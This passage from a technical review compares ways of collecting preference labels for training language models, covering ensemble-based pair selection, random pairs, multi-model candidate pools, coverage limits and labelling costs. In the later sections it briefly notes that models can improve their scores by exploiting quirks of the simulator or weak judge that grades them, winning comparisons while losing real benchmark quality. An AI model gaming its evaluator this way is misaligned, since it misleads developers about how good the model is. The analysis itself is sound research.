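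A reward model replaced human labellers during the experiment. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. It scored both responses, and the program turned the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to draw the winner at random. The labels therefore contained realistic noise, unlike those in most of the robot experiments.

The method keeps a separate reward model and measures its uncertainty. A shared neural network processes the prompt and the response, and a small network on top, called a head, turns the result into a reward. Asghari and colleagues add 100 more heads, each of which adjusts the main estimate using a fixed random network and another trained on the labels. As in RUNE, disagreement among the heads tends to shrink where labels accumulate. Together, the extra heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

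For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would be preferred, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predicted probability varies most between heads. Unlike PR-LSVI's rule, this rule avoids comparisons whose outcome is already nearly certain. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The system ranked "positive" against "Neutral" as the most informative pair and "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative.

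Asghari and colleagues compared four methods that differ in more than exploration:

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Affirmative nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial model | Random | No |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random | No |
| Online | Updated after every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses | Yes |
| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 labels | Pair with the most disagreement | Yes |

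The *affirmative nudge* prevented a collapse in performance that occurred in earlier online methods after some number of batches. The model normally learns from a response in proportion to the response's predicted chance of winning, minus one half. The nudge adds a small positive constant to this signal. This worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model.

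The tenfold saving therefore combines the effects of frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues report it only for all three together, so it can't be credited to exploration alone. The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of exploration. Those two methods also use different kinds of heads, but the researchers found that the more complex head didn't help the other methods, so the comparison isolates the choice of pairs fairly well. The information-directed method did better than the online one, which did much better than the offline one.

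Their other headline figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extended both curves, which suggested that a million labels with exploration would match a billion without it. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline method had in the experiment. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, each method's gap to a perfect win rate must also keep shrinking as a power of the label count, with an exponent about 2.2 times as large for the new model as for the offline method. The experiment doesn't test whether this pattern continues that far.

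Even the tenfold figure may not hold with human labellers. The same simulator labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final models, so a method could improve its score by learning the simulator's peculiarities. Besides labels, the online methods need computation to generate about 32 responses per label, 16 for choosing the pair and 16 for an additional update.

### Random pairs as a strong competitor

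Another study from 2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues), found almost no benefit from choosing pairs. It compared two versions of online DPO on models with up to seven billion parameters. In both, the current model wrote the responses. One version picked pairs at random, and the other chose the prompts on which the model's responses were most varied, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. The second version's win rate wasn't consistently higher, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

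Choosing the pairs with the largest estimated difference is a strange way to look for information, because their labels are the easiest to predict. The result therefore doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues, whose rule avoids such pairs. It also covers only ways of choosing among the current model's responses, so it doesn't show whether updating the model between labels is worthwhile.

Choosing pairs more carefully did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs and one of the judges, it lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks because some training runs collapsed. With carefully chosen pairs, its score hardly changed.

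Comparing responses that differ greatly in quality can be useful when the candidates are varied. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 models in 12 families, and used a reward model with uncertainty estimates to find pairs that might differ greatly in quality. A language model then judged the pairs. Models trained on the resulting datasets performed as well as or better than models trained on datasets from fixed selection rules, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

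One likely reason is that a preference label has two uses. It measures the hidden reward, which works best when the two responses are close in quality. In DPO it is also a training example, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad response can be useful even when the winner was predictable. The variety of the candidates probably matters too. Responses from a single model may be so similar that a random pair is about as good as any other, while responses from 30 models of very different quality offer much more choice.

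Melikidze and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no labeling. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's response is better. The rule performed well only when the data was used for DPO. It is strictly reward-agnostic, but it works only where larger models reliably give better responses.

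### Responses the base model rarely writes

All these methods can collect preferences only on responses that some model has produced. If the current model writes a good answer one time in ten, a set of 16 responses contains at least one good answer 81 per cent of the time. If it does so one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent. When the set contains no good answer, choosing better among its 120 pairs can't supply one.

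*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this limit by assuming that an algorithm can access the base model only by sampling from it. The paper finds that *coverage*, roughly how much probability the base model gives to good responses, is necessary for computationally efficient learning. XPO's guarantee doesn't remove this limit, because it shows that few labels can be enough even if coverage is poor, but not how to find the right policy without an enormous amount of computation.

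Online training can extend coverage gradually. A model that almost never writes a complete proof may sometimes write a useful first step. If labellers prefer that step, the updated model will write it more often and sometimes reach the second step. This gradual progress isn't possible with a fixed batch from the initial model, or if labellers don't prefer an incomplete proof to a wrong one.

It isn't clear whether deliberate exploration can do more than sharpen the base model, which means making good answers it could already produce more frequent. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* raises this question, but the preference experiments described here don't settle it, because they measure win rates and benchmark scores, not whether the base model could practically have produced the final answers.

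### When labels are almost free

The four experiments on choosing responses all used programs to provide the labels. Saving labels is less valuable when judging responses takes no more compute than generating them, which may be true of these programs.

The 20-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured gives a rough break-even point. Suppose the computing for one cycle costs 1 unit with random pairs and 20.2 units with chosen pairs, and each cycle also needs one label. If a label costs 1 unit, choosing pairs saves money only if it cuts the number of labels by a factor of more than 10.6. If a human label costs 50 units, a factor of 1.4 is enough. When surgeons or other experts provide the labels, computing is unlikely to be the main expense.

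Cheap labels from a program also weaken the practical case for collecting all the labels in one batch. A single batch spares people from waiting while a robot explores, but a program is always available and can judge 64 pairs after every update.

The quality of the labels then matters more than their number. With a weak reward model as judge, some of the models trained by Oh and colleagues won more than 90 per cent of comparisons while losing more than ten points on standard benchmarks. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce its mistakes. Human labels are still useful where automatic judges are unreliable, and an uncertainty estimate could help to find those cases. But heads that all learn from the same faulty judge can make the same errors, which an estimate based on their disagreement would miss.

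### One batch or many

For language models, the evidence favours adaptive collection, mainly because an improving model writes better responses to compare. The clearest support comes from Asghari and colleagues, whose methods can be compared at the same number of labels. The evidence for choosing pairs by uncertainty is weaker. It comes largely from Asghari and colleagues' experiment and Melikidze and colleagues' results. The gains from DEPO are small, and those in Oh and colleagues' tests are inconsistent. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument, with a design rule for which the number of labels needed depends on the difficulty of the particular problem rather than on the worst case.

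None of these experiments tests the strongest form of reward-agnostic collection. The offline method that needed 200,000 labels compared random pairs from one model. A stronger fixed batch would take responses from many models, as Melikidze and colleagues do, and choose pairs that cover the feature space, as REGIME does. One could also choose pairs with Asghari and colleagues' 100 heads before collecting any labels, because the heads start with different random weights. The untrained heads produced the example with "positive" and "Neutral". Labelling such a batch once and comparing it with online training, using equal numbers of labels and responses, would show how much of the tenfold saving depends on receiving labels during collection.

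Until someone runs that test, a planned batch of comparisons makes the most sense for language models when experts can label only once. It might also suit agents whose tools behave unpredictably, but Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work.
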